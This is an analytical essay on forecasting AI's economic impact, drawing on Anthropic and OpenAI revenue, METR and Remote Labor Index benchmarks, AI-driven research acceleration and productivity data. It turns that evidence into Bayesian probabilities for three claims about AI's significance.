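The two companies also count sales through partners differently. When a customer buys access through a cloud provider such as Amazon, Anthropic records the full price as revenue, while OpenAI records only the share it receives. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through cloud marketplaces, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026). Under OpenAI's method, Anthropic's $81 billion run rate would fall to about $73 billion if it kept 80 percent of those sales, or to about $49 billion, roughly the same as OpenAI's, if it kept 20 percent. PitchBook (2026), a financial data firm, argues that this kind of mismatch accounts for most of the gap between the two companies' ratios of valuation to revenue.

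This matters a good deal to investors choosing between companies. The full price is arguably the better measure for judging AI as a technology, because it is what customers were willing to pay. But adding Anthropic's revenue to the cloud providers' risks counting the same sale twice.

AI companies also buy from one another. Amazon and Alphabet own large stakes in Anthropic and sell it computing power, so some of the money they invest comes back as cloud sales. Ehsan notes that this makes it hard to tell how much demand for their cloud services would exist without the investment. The arrangement inflates the cloud companies' revenue more than Anthropic's. Anthropic's revenue would be circular if its customers were mainly other AI firms spending investors' money.

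Some evidence suggests that Anthropic's revenue growth doesn't come mainly from customers spending investors' money. Its five largest customers provided about 25 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. If we excluded a quarter of third-quarter revenue to remove all five, almost $13 billion would remain, nine times the total a year earlier. The number of customers paying at least $100,000 grew from about 950 to 11,900 over the same year, roughly as fast as revenue, so the growth didn't come from a few big buyers. But smaller customers could be AI startups too, and nobody has published a breakdown. Anthropic also estimates that 5 to 7 percent of its revenue came from customers it later found breaking its usage rules, and it may not want to keep that business.

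A company can grow quickly by selling below cost, and this is a bigger concern for OpenAI than for Anthropic. Anthropic's operating loss of $567 million was about 3 percent of its revenue and included $2 billion in non-cash charges for matching employees' donations, so its revenue roughly covered its other costs. OpenAI lost $13.5 billion on about $10 billion of revenue, so it spent more than twice what it took in. Much of that spending presumably went to training new models and serving free users, so its paid services may be profitable on their own. But we don't know how many of its customers would stay if prices had to cover all its costs.

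Falling prices, by contrast, make revenue understate how fast use is growing. Anthropic reported that lower prices and discounts cost it about $600 million in revenue between the second and third quarters.

Anthropic has also committed to spend about $895 billion, or 13 times its annualized third-quarter revenue, mostly on computing. If demand for its models slows, the company could be in serious trouble even if people keep using AI.

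### Likelihood ratios for the three claims

None of this evidence gives a likelihood ratio directly, because nobody has a list of failed technologies with their users and revenue at the same age. The ranges below are judgments based on users and revenue as a single body of evidence, since people who pay for AI contribute to both.

For (a), suppose that 200 heralded technologies have faded away and that none of them ever had a billion regular users and more than $100 billion a year in sales. The chance that a failure would look like AI is then about 0.5 percent by Laplace's rule, or 1.5 percent by the more cautious 3/N. If between a quarter and a half of lasting technologies get this big this early, the likelihood ratio is between 17 and 100. The figure of 200 is made up, but there is no obvious example of a failed technology that got this big.

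A technology can fail (b) in two ways. It can disappear, or it can stay in use without making the economy measurably more productive. AI's users and revenue make the first outcome very unlikely. If half of all failures are technologies that disappear, which is within the range that Gartner's charts allow, ruling them out doubles the odds of (b). Users and revenue are much weaker evidence against the second outcome, since Facebook and TikTok also kept a billion users without measurably raising productivity. Unlike those companies, AI developers earn much of their money from businesses that pay to get work done. Such revenue is perhaps 1.5 to 4 times as common among technologies that go on to raise productivity as among those that don't. Together with the doubling, this multiplies the odds of (b) by between 3 and 8.

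Ruling out disappearance again doubles the odds of (c), change comparable to the industrial revolution, but the figures provide little other evidence for it. Farming and steam power spread slowly, so rapid early sales are not a known sign of a revolution. Combined revenue of $105 billion is only about a thousandth of the world economy, so AI could grow many times larger and still fall short of (c).

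| Claim | Likelihood ratio for users and revenue | If the prior already assumes that AI will last |
|---|---|---|
| (a) lasting, widespread use | 20 to 100 | does not apply |
| (b) general-purpose technology with measurable productivity effects | 3 to 8 | 1.5 to 4 |
| (c) change comparable to the industrial revolution | 2 to 4 | 1 to 2 |

The last column is for a forecaster who starts from the record of technologies that stayed in use, which already rules out disappearance.

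Another year of sales could change the figure for (c) more than the other figures. You and Bye calculate that if revenue kept tripling every year, it would equal the world economy in about six years. They don't expect this, but the calculation implies that growth must either slow down soon or transform the economy. Suppose a further tripling by August 2027, to more than $300 billion, is three times as likely if AI is about to transform the economy as it is otherwise. Seeing it would then triple the odds of (c), while growth of 20 or 30 percent, normal for a mature technology company, would lower them.

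## How much benchmarks, completed work and productivity tell us

Sales figures show that customers pay for AI, but not what it does for them. Evidence of that comes in stages. First a model scores well on a test, and then it completes jobs that somebody would have paid a person to do. Next, firms that use it get more done per hour, and eventually output per hour rises across the economy. AI could stall between any two of these stages, so early results can be strong evidence that AI is capable but weak evidence that it will transform the economy.

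We can work out how weak. Suppose AI can transform the economy only if it can do most office work, and that a certain test score is 90 percent likely from a model with that ability and 1 percent likely from a model without it. The likelihood ratio for the ability is then 90. For the transformation, we also need q, the chance that AI would have the ability even if no transformation were coming:

likelihood ratio for transformation = 0.90 / (0.90 × q + 0.01 × (1 − q))

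The ratio is only 1.7 if q is 60 percent, but 9.1 if q is 10 percent. It can't exceed 1/q, however good the test is. Two people can therefore agree about what a score proves about a model but disagree about what it means for society, because someone who expects laws and organizations to hold AI back will choose a high q, and someone who expects AI to clear those obstacles away will choose a low one.

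### A steep trend in test results

METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, times skilled people on a set of software tasks and then finds the length of task that a model completes half the time. This length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2024, a rise of nearly 400-fold in five years. METR's later results include:

| Model | Released | Task length at 50% success | Task length at 80% success |
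|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 6 hours 34 minutes | 55 minutes |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | 6 hours 30 minutes | 47 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 11 hours 59 minutes | 1 hour 10 minutes |

The length of tasks that AI models can complete with 80 percent success reached three hours by April. Two models released in the same month can differ nearly twofold, so a single result is weak evidence of the pace of progress, but the trend over several years is much too large to be noise.

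The last column matters more to an employer because many jobs require a success rate above 80%. Claude Opus 4.6 could finish half of the tasks that take a person twelve hours, but it reached an 80% success rate only on tasks about a tenth as long.

Tests like this become less informative as models improve, partly because they saturate, meaning that the best models succeed at nearly everything on them. Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that METR's longest task takes 30 hours and that the newest model was already off the scale. A saturated test tends to hide progress because it can't distinguish a model that is slightly better from one that is far better.

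Benchmarks can make AI look more capable than it is at ordinary work, because test designers favor tasks with clear instructions and answers that a computer can check, which suit AI best. METR scored its tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as mistakes that can't be undone and goals that are hard to measure. Messiness lowered the models' performance more than people's. But the models were improving about as fast on messy tasks as on tidy ones, so the choice of tasks seems to have inflated estimates of AI's ability more than estimates of how fast it is improving.

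Developers can also train models to do well on a particular test. Only 14 of METR's tasks took people between one and four hours, the range in which models made most of their progress in 2025. Many of those 14 concerned cybersecurity, so a developer who trained a model on security puzzles could raise its score considerably without making it any better at bookkeeping.

### Paid freelance projects

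A better test would use work that someone had paid for. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes such a test, built from 240 freelance projects in 23 categories, including architecture, game development, animation and data analysis. Most came from professionals on the platform Upwork, who supplied the client's instructions, the input files and their own finished work. The average project had taken a person 28.9 hours and cost $633, though half took less than 11.5 hours.

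An AI agent gets the same instructions and files as the professional. Three trained judges compare its result with the professional's and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The judges agreed 94 percent of the time. Mazeika and colleagues keep 230 of the projects private to stop developers from training on them.

In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. Judges found poor quality in 46 percent of the AI results and missing parts in 36 percent. Failures included an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported in November 2026 that Claude Fable 5.2 had succeeded on 41.3 percent.

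With 230 projects, chance could move that figure by six or seven points either way, far less than the rise. The choice of model matters more. In Anthropic's table, two other leading models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, were at about 21 percent, so the increase over 13 months was eightfold or sixteenfold, depending on the model.

A rise like this can suddenly make AI worth trying for clients. Suppose a client has an AI attempt a $200 project and hires a person if it fails. At a success rate of 2.5 percent, the attempt saves money only if running the AI and checking its work cost less than $5 in total. At 41.3 percent, the limit is about $83. Trying AI first probably became worthwhile for many projects within the year, although most attempts still fail and clients have to identify which ones.

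The index leaves out work that involves talking to the client, belonging to a team or waiting for results to appear, which covers a great deal of ordinary employment. The first agents also did better on cheap projects. The best one completed 2.5 percent of the projects, which made up only 1.2 percent of the total value. Judges had at most 20 minutes for each comparison, and Mazeika and colleagues expected them to agree less often as AI results became more complex.

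Even so, this is much better evidence than a score on exam questions, because clients had paid for the work and most of it was outside programming, a field where AI was already strong. But it only shows what AI can do in a trial. Nobody has published a matching count of how many clients stopped hiring freelancers.

### Open problems in mathematics

Open problems in mathematics are a test that nobody could have designed to make AI look good, because mathematicians chose them decades ago and had no solutions to leak. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, by the LessWrong writer djbinder (December 2026), ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Mathematicians and AI had resolved 32 of the top 100 in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, when the record for a single year was four.

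Davidson's rate for notable conjectures, about one in 170 solved a year, fits the earlier record reasonably well, since it implies about 20 solutions among 100 problems over those 34 years. But it would have predicted only 0.3 solutions in six months, about a hundredth of the actual number. A forecaster who relied on it would have had no warning of the change.

djbinder found no support for the possible explanation that AI only does the easier half of the job, searching for counterexamples. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results and a quarter of human results over the past decade.

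These results are close to conclusive evidence that AI can do original work at the highest level in at least one field. They are weaker evidence about AI's effect on the economy. A mathematician can check a proof step by step, and increasingly so can a computer, but it may take a year to find out that a marketing plan has failed. Few firms need the answer to a famous conjecture. If AI is to transform the economy through research, it has to speed up work on things that people make and sell, and we would see this first in the field of AI itself.

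### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

Programming is the part of AI research that outsiders have measured most carefully, and even there the results conflict. METR (2026) reports that the models of early 2025 slowed experienced developers down and that newer ones speed them up. Developers are also poor judges of this effect. METR's (2026) report on a survey of AI users notes that developers in the early 2025 study overestimated AI's effect on the time they spent by 40 percentage points on average.

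The controlled trials, in which developers do some tasks with AI and some without, now have the opposite bias. By February, some developers were holding back the tasks on which they expected AI to help most, apparently because they didn't want to do them unaided. METR (2026) therefore regards its measured speed-up as a probable lower bound. The true speed-up is presumably between developers' own estimates and the trials' results, but that range is wide.

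METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined the pace of AI R&D across a whole company. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data, including an index that combines many benchmark scores. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes the figures. Since October 2025 the index has grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4.

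METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to build the models, doesn't explain the change. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. If so, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one, or 1.3 times if we start from the figure for all developers.

Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence METR found most informative. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to messier work. Lorica still considers the central finding significant, partly because METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

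Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that a doubled pace implies something much larger. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Her reasoning has three steps:

1. Models improve through better algorithms and through more computing power. If each supplied half of the old growth, and computing power grows no faster than before, then algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.
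2. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress rises with the square root of labor, so tripling it takes nine times the labor. The range becomes four to nine.
3. The easy ideas run out sooner at the faster pace, so the labor needed keeps growing. Cotra's guess for today is about ten times.

Anthropic's staff estimate their own speed-up from AI at about 12 times, which Cotra finds surprisingly close to her own figure. The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because METR has found that people exaggerate such effects and each step of her estimate rests on an assumption that could be far off. Her third step can also be a reason to expect less from AI, since if ideas get harder to find, AI has to keep getting more helpful just to maintain the present pace.

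Other parts of the work can also become the bottleneck. In a post, Kwa, another METR researcher, examined why researchers can produce much more code without making proportionally more progress. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and the rest of the work takes as long as before, even instant coding can only double output. One reader of the post reported that AI lets a product team test more ideas, but the team finds good ones about as often as before.

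Google DeepMind's account of its own research was quite different. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, finds that "there is no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". It also finds that AI is automating some parts of the work while humans remain involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

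Then, in late November, DeepMind's new chief attributed Gemini's recovery to recursive self-improvement, according to DeepTech's *Gemini为什么突然又行了？* (2026). The research firm SemiAnalysis had written in August that DeepMind was no longer a frontier lab, so he had a reason to make its methods sound advanced. A company writing a safety report, by contrast, has some reason to be cautious about such claims. The role of self-improvement could also have grown a little in six weeks, though probably not from nothing to a major factor.

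Anthropic and DeepMind may differ, or the results may reflect different measurements. METR looked at how fast scores rose, while DeepMind asked whether the whole research process had sped up. The evidence supports a real acceleration of uncertain size in at least one leading company, but not yet across the industry. This matters most for the fast versions of claim (c), which depend on self-improvement.

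### Ordinary firms

Outside the AI industry, the effects are much smaller. In Yotzov and colleagues' survey of senior executives, nine in ten had seen no effect on productivity. Some firms may still have made large gains that an average doesn't show. In *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, 冯 (2026) reports that the Harvard economist Jason Furman divides firms into three groups. Most haven't really used AI at scale. Some have become less productive for now, because they spent money hiring people to work out how to use it and have gained little from it. Perhaps a tenth have worked out how to use it and gained a lot.

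If that tenth raises its productivity by 20 percent, another fifth of firms lose 5 percent while they experiment, and all firms are the same size, average productivity rises by only 1 percent. Economists call an early dip followed by a later rise a J-curve. Furman expects the firms in the dip to come out of it and the firms that haven't started to follow, even if the models never improve again. But some of those other firms may do work for which AI is less useful.

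### The whole economy

AI has already changed the US economy through spending. Companies are putting about $840 billion a year, or 2.5 percent of GDP, into data centers and the equipment inside them. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate how much the growth in this spending has raised GDP so far. By the third quarter of 2026, the spending was above its earlier trend by 1.3 percent of GDP. Furman assumes that three-quarters of that extra spending went on imports, which don't add to US output. The remaining quarter is about 0.3 percent of GDP, which is also roughly the model's estimate.

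The accompanying boom in share prices made people richer and more willing to spend, which brings the total to about 0.6 percent. Furman stresses that this figure comes from a single model. It is nearly useless as evidence for claim (b), because building a data center adds to GDP whether or not anybody ever finds a good use for it.

For (b) we need productivity, usually measured as output per hour of work. In November Furman thought that signs of a gain from AI were beginning to appear but were "debatable and not large". Economists looking at much the same data disagree even about whether there is a productivity boom to explain:

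| Who | Measured US productivity growth | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Erik Brynjolfsson | doubled in 2025 | AI's "harvest phase" has begun |
| Jason Furman | 2.1% a year since the end of 2019 | AI added perhaps 0.5 points in total |
| The Economist | about 1.9% in 2025 | slightly below the long-run average |
| CSIS, a US think tank | about 2.5% | no technology boom after adjusting for the business cycle |
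| Ilian Mihov | slower in 2026 than in 2024 and 2025 | no gain once equipment is counted |

Brynjolfsson's view comes from Ma (2026), *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*. The third and fourth rows come from The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* and CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*. 冯's article gives the figures from Furman and from Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD.

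CSIS's adjustment matters because firms run their machines and staff harder when demand is strong, which raises output per hour without any new technology. Most of the recent rise in productivity growth also came before generative AI had spread, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper by Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026). They judge AI's own effect to be small so far.

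Furman's figure of 0.5 points is plausible. If it all came after ChatGPT's release, it amounts to less than 0.15 points a year, too little to detect reliably in any national statistic. It is also about a quarter of the 2.2 percent of working time that US workers believe AI saves them. Workers may be exaggerating the savings or spending some of the saved time on something other than more work.

### Two readings of a small effect

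One reading is that important technologies begin this way. EconoFact's *Tracking the AI Boom* (2025) notes that railroads and the internet also had a limited effect on overall productivity at first. Observers have also missed productivity gains while they were happening. Smith (2026), in *What the AI boom is doing for Americans*, recalls that the economist Paul Krugman predicted in 1998 that the internet would matter no more to the economy than the fax machine, when a productivity boom driven by information technology was already under way.

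Carollo and colleagues think AI appears to meet the definition of a general-purpose technology, and that large and lasting productivity effects are likely. They also cite AI's solution of the Navier-Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems, as a sign that it is speeding up research in general.

The same evidence would also fit a technology that goes on to disappoint. The expert systems of the 1980s saved individual companies money but had no visible effect on national productivity, then or later. EconoFact notes that railroads soon made canals redundant and suggests that a better technology could do the same to today's language models. CSIS finds that the current data look nothing like those from the internet build-out, the most recent boom that raised productivity.

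A small effect after four years is therefore weak evidence in either direction. If 90 percent of general-purpose technologies and 98 percent of disappointments show no clear gain by then, the likelihood ratio is 0.90 / 0.98, or about 0.92. A forecaster who sees no clear gain should therefore lower the odds of (b) by about 8 percent. Hardly anyone in the debate proposes a change that small.

Better data could separate the two readings. Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a note for the Federal Reserve, covers public data for judging AI's impact, and three kinds of result would be especially informative:

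| Data | If AI is a general-purpose technology at an early stage | If AI is going to disappoint |
|---|---|---|
| Output per hour at early adopters, compared with similar firms that waited | A gap opens after the initial dip and keeps widening | No gap after several years of heavy use |
| Prices of the kinds of freelance work in the Remote Labor Index | They fall as AI succeeds more often | They hold, because clients still hire people |
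| US productivity growth, adjusted for the business cycle | It stays near 2.5% a year | It returns to about 1.5% |

Benchmarks and completed work should give an answer sooner than productivity. Suppose productivity growth typically varies by one percentage point from year to year for reasons unrelated to AI. The uncertainty in an average over n years is then 1/√n points, so it takes four years of data before a one-point rise is twice the uncertainty, and sixteen years for a half-point rise. Growth of 10 percent a year, which Furman says some people in Silicon Valley expect, would be obvious within a year or so. Economy-wide data could therefore confirm a rapid version of (c) long before they could settle (b).

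### Likelihood ratios from capability and productivity

Customers pay for AI largely because it can do the work, so these results overlap with the evidence from users and revenue and should count only for what they add to it. They add little for (a), lasting and widespread use, because the evidence from users had already nearly settled it. Still, a product that can finish paid projects gives people one more reason to keep it, so a ratio of 1 to 1.5 seems fair.

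For (b) and (c), we compare three ways AI might turn out. The percentages below are judgments, including the starting weights, which we use only to combine the rows. We count the test scores, freelance projects, mathematics and research speed-up as one piece of evidence, called "capability results", because they all come from the same few models.

| How AI turns out | Starting weight | Chance of the capability results | Chance of no clear productivity gain yet |
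|---|---|---|---|
| Transformative | 5% | 90% | 80% |
| General-purpose but not transformative | 55% | 40% | 90% |
| In lasting use, with no measurable effect on productivity | 40% | 15% | 98% |

Multiplying the last two columns gives the chance of seeing both kinds of evidence, which is 72 percent in the first row, 36 percent in the second and 14.7 percent in the third. Claim (b) is true in the first two rows, whose weighted average is 39 percent, so its likelihood ratio is 39 / 14.7, or 2.7. Claim (c) is true only in the first row. The weighted average of the other two is 27 percent, so the likelihood ratio for (c) is 72 / 27, which is also 2.7.

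The ratios depend mostly on how likely the capability results would be if AI turned out to be less important. A skeptic might put that probability at 60 percent in the second row and 30 percent in the third, which would lower the ratios to 1.9 for (b) and 1.6 for (c). An enthusiast who chose 25 and 5 percent would get 5.4 and 4.8.

| Claim | Likelihood ratio, after counting users and revenue |
|---|---|
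| (a) lasting, widespread use | 1 to 1.5 |
| (b) general-purpose technology with measurable productivity effects | 2 to 5 |
| (c) change comparable to the industrial revolution | 1.5 to 5 |

The range for (c) assumes no deadline. If the claim is that AI will transform the economy by 2030, the lack of a clear productivity gain counts much more against it, because a change that large should already be visible in some national figures. Lowering the chance of no clear gain in the first row from 80 percent to 30 would cut the ratio for (c) from 2.7 to 1.0, so the capability results and the productivity data would cancel out.

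## The conversion worked through for three claims about AI

To turn the historical record into a probability for AI, we need a prior and a likelihood ratio for AI's own results. A prior of 5 percent is the same as odds of 1:19. Evidence with a ratio of 20 raises the odds to 20:19, a probability of 51 percent. The same evidence would bring someone who started at 0.1 percent only to 2 percent:

| Prior | Ratio of 3 | Ratio of 20 | Ratio of 100 |
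|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 2% | 9% |
| 5% | 14% | 51% | 84% |
| 40% | 67% | 93% | 98.5% |
| 70% | 88% | 98% | 99.6% |

Each row reflects a view of what AI is like. Someone who starts at 0.1 percent thinks success would be almost unprecedented, as Mauboussin and Callahan found for OpenAI's sales forecast. Even a ratio of 100 leaves this person more than 90 percent sure the claim is false. Someone who starts at 5 percent treats AI like one of the 101 medical promises. The size of the ratio matters most to this person, because it can put their final estimate anywhere from 14 to 84 percent.

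Someone who starts at a prior of 40 percent treats AI as an ordinary heralded technology, near the middle of the range consistent with Gartner's charts. Starting at 70 percent means giving AI about the same chance as a typical topic in Japan's expert surveys.

Some other collections of forecasts also did well. *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon* reports an average accuracy of 0.76 for forecasts made in the 1990s about 2020. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, reviewed 100 innovations from a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, who had called them very likely by 2000. Fewer than half were good forecasts that came true on time, but about 80 percent of those about computers and communication were correct. AI belongs to the field with the better record, which is an argument for the 70 percent row. But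 these rates mostly measure whether an innovation appeared, so they apply at most to claim (a), lasting and widespread use.

### A probability for each claim

For (a) we use a prior of 40 percent. The Economist's figures are consistent with anything from 20 to 70 percent, so this prior is based at least partly on a count.

Nobody has counted the technologies that might have become general-purpose technologies and didn't, so the prior for claim (b) is a judgment. We use 15 percent, with a range of 5 to 30. For claim (c), change comparable to the industrial revolution, there have been at most two successes. If a hundred technologies had once seemed as promising as AI, the rate would be 2 percent. The hundred is a guess, so we use a range of 0.1 to 5 percent.

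We get the likelihood ratios by multiplying the range for users and revenue by the range for capability and productivity, which already excludes the overlap between the two. For (b), multiplying 3 to 8 by 2 to 5 gives 6 to 40. The table's last column shows the discount for a claimant who is 90 percent sure of the claim.

| Claim | Prior | Likelihood ratio | Final probability | Discount from 90% |
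|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) lasting, widespread use | 40% (20 to 70) | 50 (20 to 150) | 97% (83 to 99.7) | none |
| (b) general-purpose technology with measurable productivity effects | 15% (5 to 30) | 15 (6 to 40) | 73% (24 to 94) | 19% |
| (c) change comparable to the industrial revolution | 2% (0.1 to 5) | 8 (3 to 20) | 14% (0.3 to 51) | 84% |

We can measure AI's users, sales and test scores, but for all three claims we have to use judgment to estimate how often a technology that later disappointed would have had similar results. The single figures are therefore illustrations, and the ranges reflect the uncertainty better.

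The probability of (a) is high whichever prior one starts from. For (c), it could be almost anything up to 50%, mostly because the prior is so uncertain. The prior odds vary by a factor of about 50, while the likelihood ratio varies by a factor of only seven. Two people who disagree about (c) would probably learn more by comparing their reference classes than by arguing about the latest benchmark.

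The experts on the LEAP panel gave a 35 percent chance that AI's impact will at least match agriculture's by 2040. With a ratio of 8, they would have needed a prior of about 6 percent, slightly above our range, to reach that estimate.

### Checking the answers against one another

A technology can't transform the economy without affecting productivity, or affect productivity for long without staying in use. So (c) can't be more likely than (b), nor (b) more likely than (a). Our point estimates of 97 percent for (a), 73 percent for (b) and 14 percent for (c) meet this condition.

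A forecaster can easily fail this test by choosing the numbers for each claim separately. Suppose a forecaster gives (b) a prior of 10 percent and a ratio of 6, and gives (c) a prior of 5 percent and a ratio of 20. The priors are in the right order and both ratios are within our ranges. But the results are 40 percent for (b) and 51 percent for (c), and (c) can't be more likely than (b). The forecaster has read the same evidence more generously for (c) than for (b).

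A safer method is to divide the future into mutually exclusive outcomes. The priors for the four outcomes below follow from the priors for the three claims. For instance, subtracting the 15 percent prior for (b) from the 40 percent prior for (a) leaves 25 percent for a technology that lasts without measurably raising productivity.

| Outcome | Prior | Final probability | Relative chance of the evidence |
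|---|---|---|---|
| AI fades | 60% | 3% | 0.05 |
| AI lasts, with no measurable effect on productivity | 25% | 24% | 1 |
| AI is a general-purpose technology but not transformative | 13% | 59% | about 5 |
| AI is transformative | 2% | 14% | about 7 |

We calculated the last column by dividing each final probability by its prior and scaling the results so that the second row equals 1. Our ratios imply that a transformative technology would be about seven times as likely to produce AI's results so far as a technology that lasts without raising productivity, but only about one and a half times as likely as an ordinary general-purpose technology.

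A reader who disagrees with a number in the last column can change it, multiply each row's prior by its relative chance, and divide each product by the sum of the products. Raising the 7 to 20 gives about 30 percent for (c), 79 percent for (b) and 98 percent for (a). Whatever numbers the reader chooses, (a) will be at least as likely as (b), and (b) at least as likely as (c), because (b) is the sum of the last two rows and (a) is the sum of the last three.

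### Three errors

*Multiplying overlapping evidence.* Suppose a forecaster thinks that AI's user numbers alone would triple the odds of (c), its revenue alone would also triple them, and its benchmark scores alone would quadruple them. Multiplying these factors gives a ratio of 36, which raises a prior of 2 percent to 42 percent. But the three kinds of evidence overlap. If revenue adds nothing once we know the user numbers, and the capability and productivity results then multiply the odds by a further 2.7, the ratio is about 8 and the prior rises to 14 percent.

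*Dual Boundary Condition Inference* (2026) discusses multiplying opinions, which suits those that rest on separate information, and taking their geometric average, which is more suitable when the information is shared. The geometric average of 3, 3 and 4 is 3.3, which would raise the prior only to 6 percent. A forecaster who doesn't know how much the three kinds of evidence overlap can treat 6 and 42 percent as rough limits.

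A rate for wide adoption is the wrong prior for (c), and using one would account for most of the confidence in the result. With the same likelihood ratio of 8, starting from the 40 percent rate for lasting use gives 84 percent, and starting from Albright's 80 percent for computers and communication gives 97 percent.

Skeptics can make the opposite mistake. If they start (a) at 2 percent because industrial revolutions are rare, a ratio of 50 raises their estimate only to 51 percent. They would then give a product with more than a billion weekly users about an even chance of staying in use.

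The 15 percent prior for (b) already allows for the many hyped technologies that disappointed people, so lowering the estimate again because of hype counts it twice. Suppose a forecaster reaches 73 percent and then halves the odds every time another company makes a grand claim about AI. After four such claims the probability is down to 14 percent, although the forecaster has learned nothing bad about AI.

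It's reasonable to doubt a particular figure, such as a run rate that nobody outside the company has verified. That doubt belongs in the figure's likelihood ratio and can lower it to 1, which means ignoring the figure. To go below 1, the forecaster would need a reason to think that failing technologies produce such figures more often than successful ones.

Enthusiasts can similarly count good news twice. For example, AI's FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 almost exactly matched what respondents had expected in a survey that Epoch AI described. Someone who had already assumed this score in their estimate for (c) shouldn't raise the estimate when the score comes out.

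### Mixing several reference classes

We gave (c) a single prior, but a forecaster may be unsure which of several very different reference classes to use. One class might contain only unprecedented events and give a prior of 0.1 percent. Another might be the long history of economic growth. Cold Takes' *Forecasting transformative AI* describes a projection of that history in which the world economy starts growing by more than 30 percent a year sometime between 2043 and 2065. Suppose the forecaster thinks this second class supports a prior of 20 percent and gives each class half the weight.

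Averaging the priors gives 10 percent, and a ratio of 8 raises that to 47 percent. If the forecaster instead updates each class separately and then averages, 0.1 percent becomes 0.8 percent, 20 percent becomes 67 percent, and the average is 34 percent. The two answers differ by 13 percentage points even though the classes, weights and evidence are the same.

The lower answer ignores that the evidence should also change how much the forecaster trusts each class. Suppose results like AI's have an 8 percent chance if (c) is true and a 1 percent chance if it is false. A forecaster who relied only on the growth class would have given these results a chance of 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.4 percent. One who relied only on the class of unprecedented events would have given them about 1 percent. The results were more likely under the growth class, so the weight on that class should rise from 50 to about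 70 percent. The average is then 0.7 × 67 + 0.3 × 0.8, or 47 percent, the same as before.

*(Non-)Commutative Aggregation* (Yang 2024) makes the reason clearer with a thought experiment. Alice thinks there is a 90 percent chance that a disease won't break out and a 10 percent chance of a mild outbreak. Bob is certain of a severe one. Then both learn that an outbreak has happened, so Alice becomes certain that it is mild and Bob remains certain that it is severe. Someone who hears only their new opinions might trust them equally, but someone who also heard the old ones would trust Alice less, because she had thought an outbreak unlikely.

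Updating the weights can also lower a forecast, as it did when the long wait for AGI reduced the weight on Laplace's rule. In another example, Davidson initially gave equal weight to first-trial probabilities of 1 in 10, 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000. The chance of AGI by 2036 was 9.5 percent with fixed weights and 5.4 percent with updated ones. He argues that anyone who mixes several such values has to update the weights, because fixed weights lead to inconsistent predictions.

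Averaging the priors first is therefore a shortcut that works only if the evidence would be equally likely in every class, both when the claim is true and when it is false. If early revenue is weaker evidence in the class of unprecedented events than in the class of historical growth, the forecaster has to update each class with its own likelihood ratio and then adjust the class weights.

Another method, logarithmic pooling, averages the logarithms of the odds. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) gives an example in which this method combines 0.1 percent and 50 percent into about 3 percent, where a plain average would give 25 percent. With this method, the order of averaging and updating no longer matters. In our example, the pooled prior is 1.6 percent, and the final answer is 11 percent whether we average first or update first.

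Logarithmic pooling has its own flaw, which *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) describes. The pooled probability of a broad claim can differ from the sum of the pooled probabilities of its parts. Suppose one class gives a 40 percent chance of an ordinary general-purpose technology and 10 percent of a transformative one, and another class gives 10 and 40. Both classes put (b), which includes both outcomes, at 50 percent. But pooling the three outcomes, with failure as the third, puts (b) at 44 percent. This is awkward for claims that contain one another, as ours do. *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (2017) points out that each pooling method succeeds where the other fails.

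If we think one of these classes is right but don't know which, a plain average with updated weights seems the better choice. But AI might resemble several classes at once, for example nuclear power in its construction costs and the internet in how it spreads. A reader of *Model Combination and Adjustment* cited tests by Monteith and colleagues in which ordinary Bayesian averaging did worse than expected because it assumes that only one model is correct, and allowing mixtures of models gave better results. There are too few past technologies to run such a test for AI, so reporting both 11 and 47 percent is more informative than choosing one.

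### Discounts on size and date

So far we have discounted only the probability that a claim will come true. A claim can also come true later or on a smaller scale than people predicted, so timing and scale need their own discounts.

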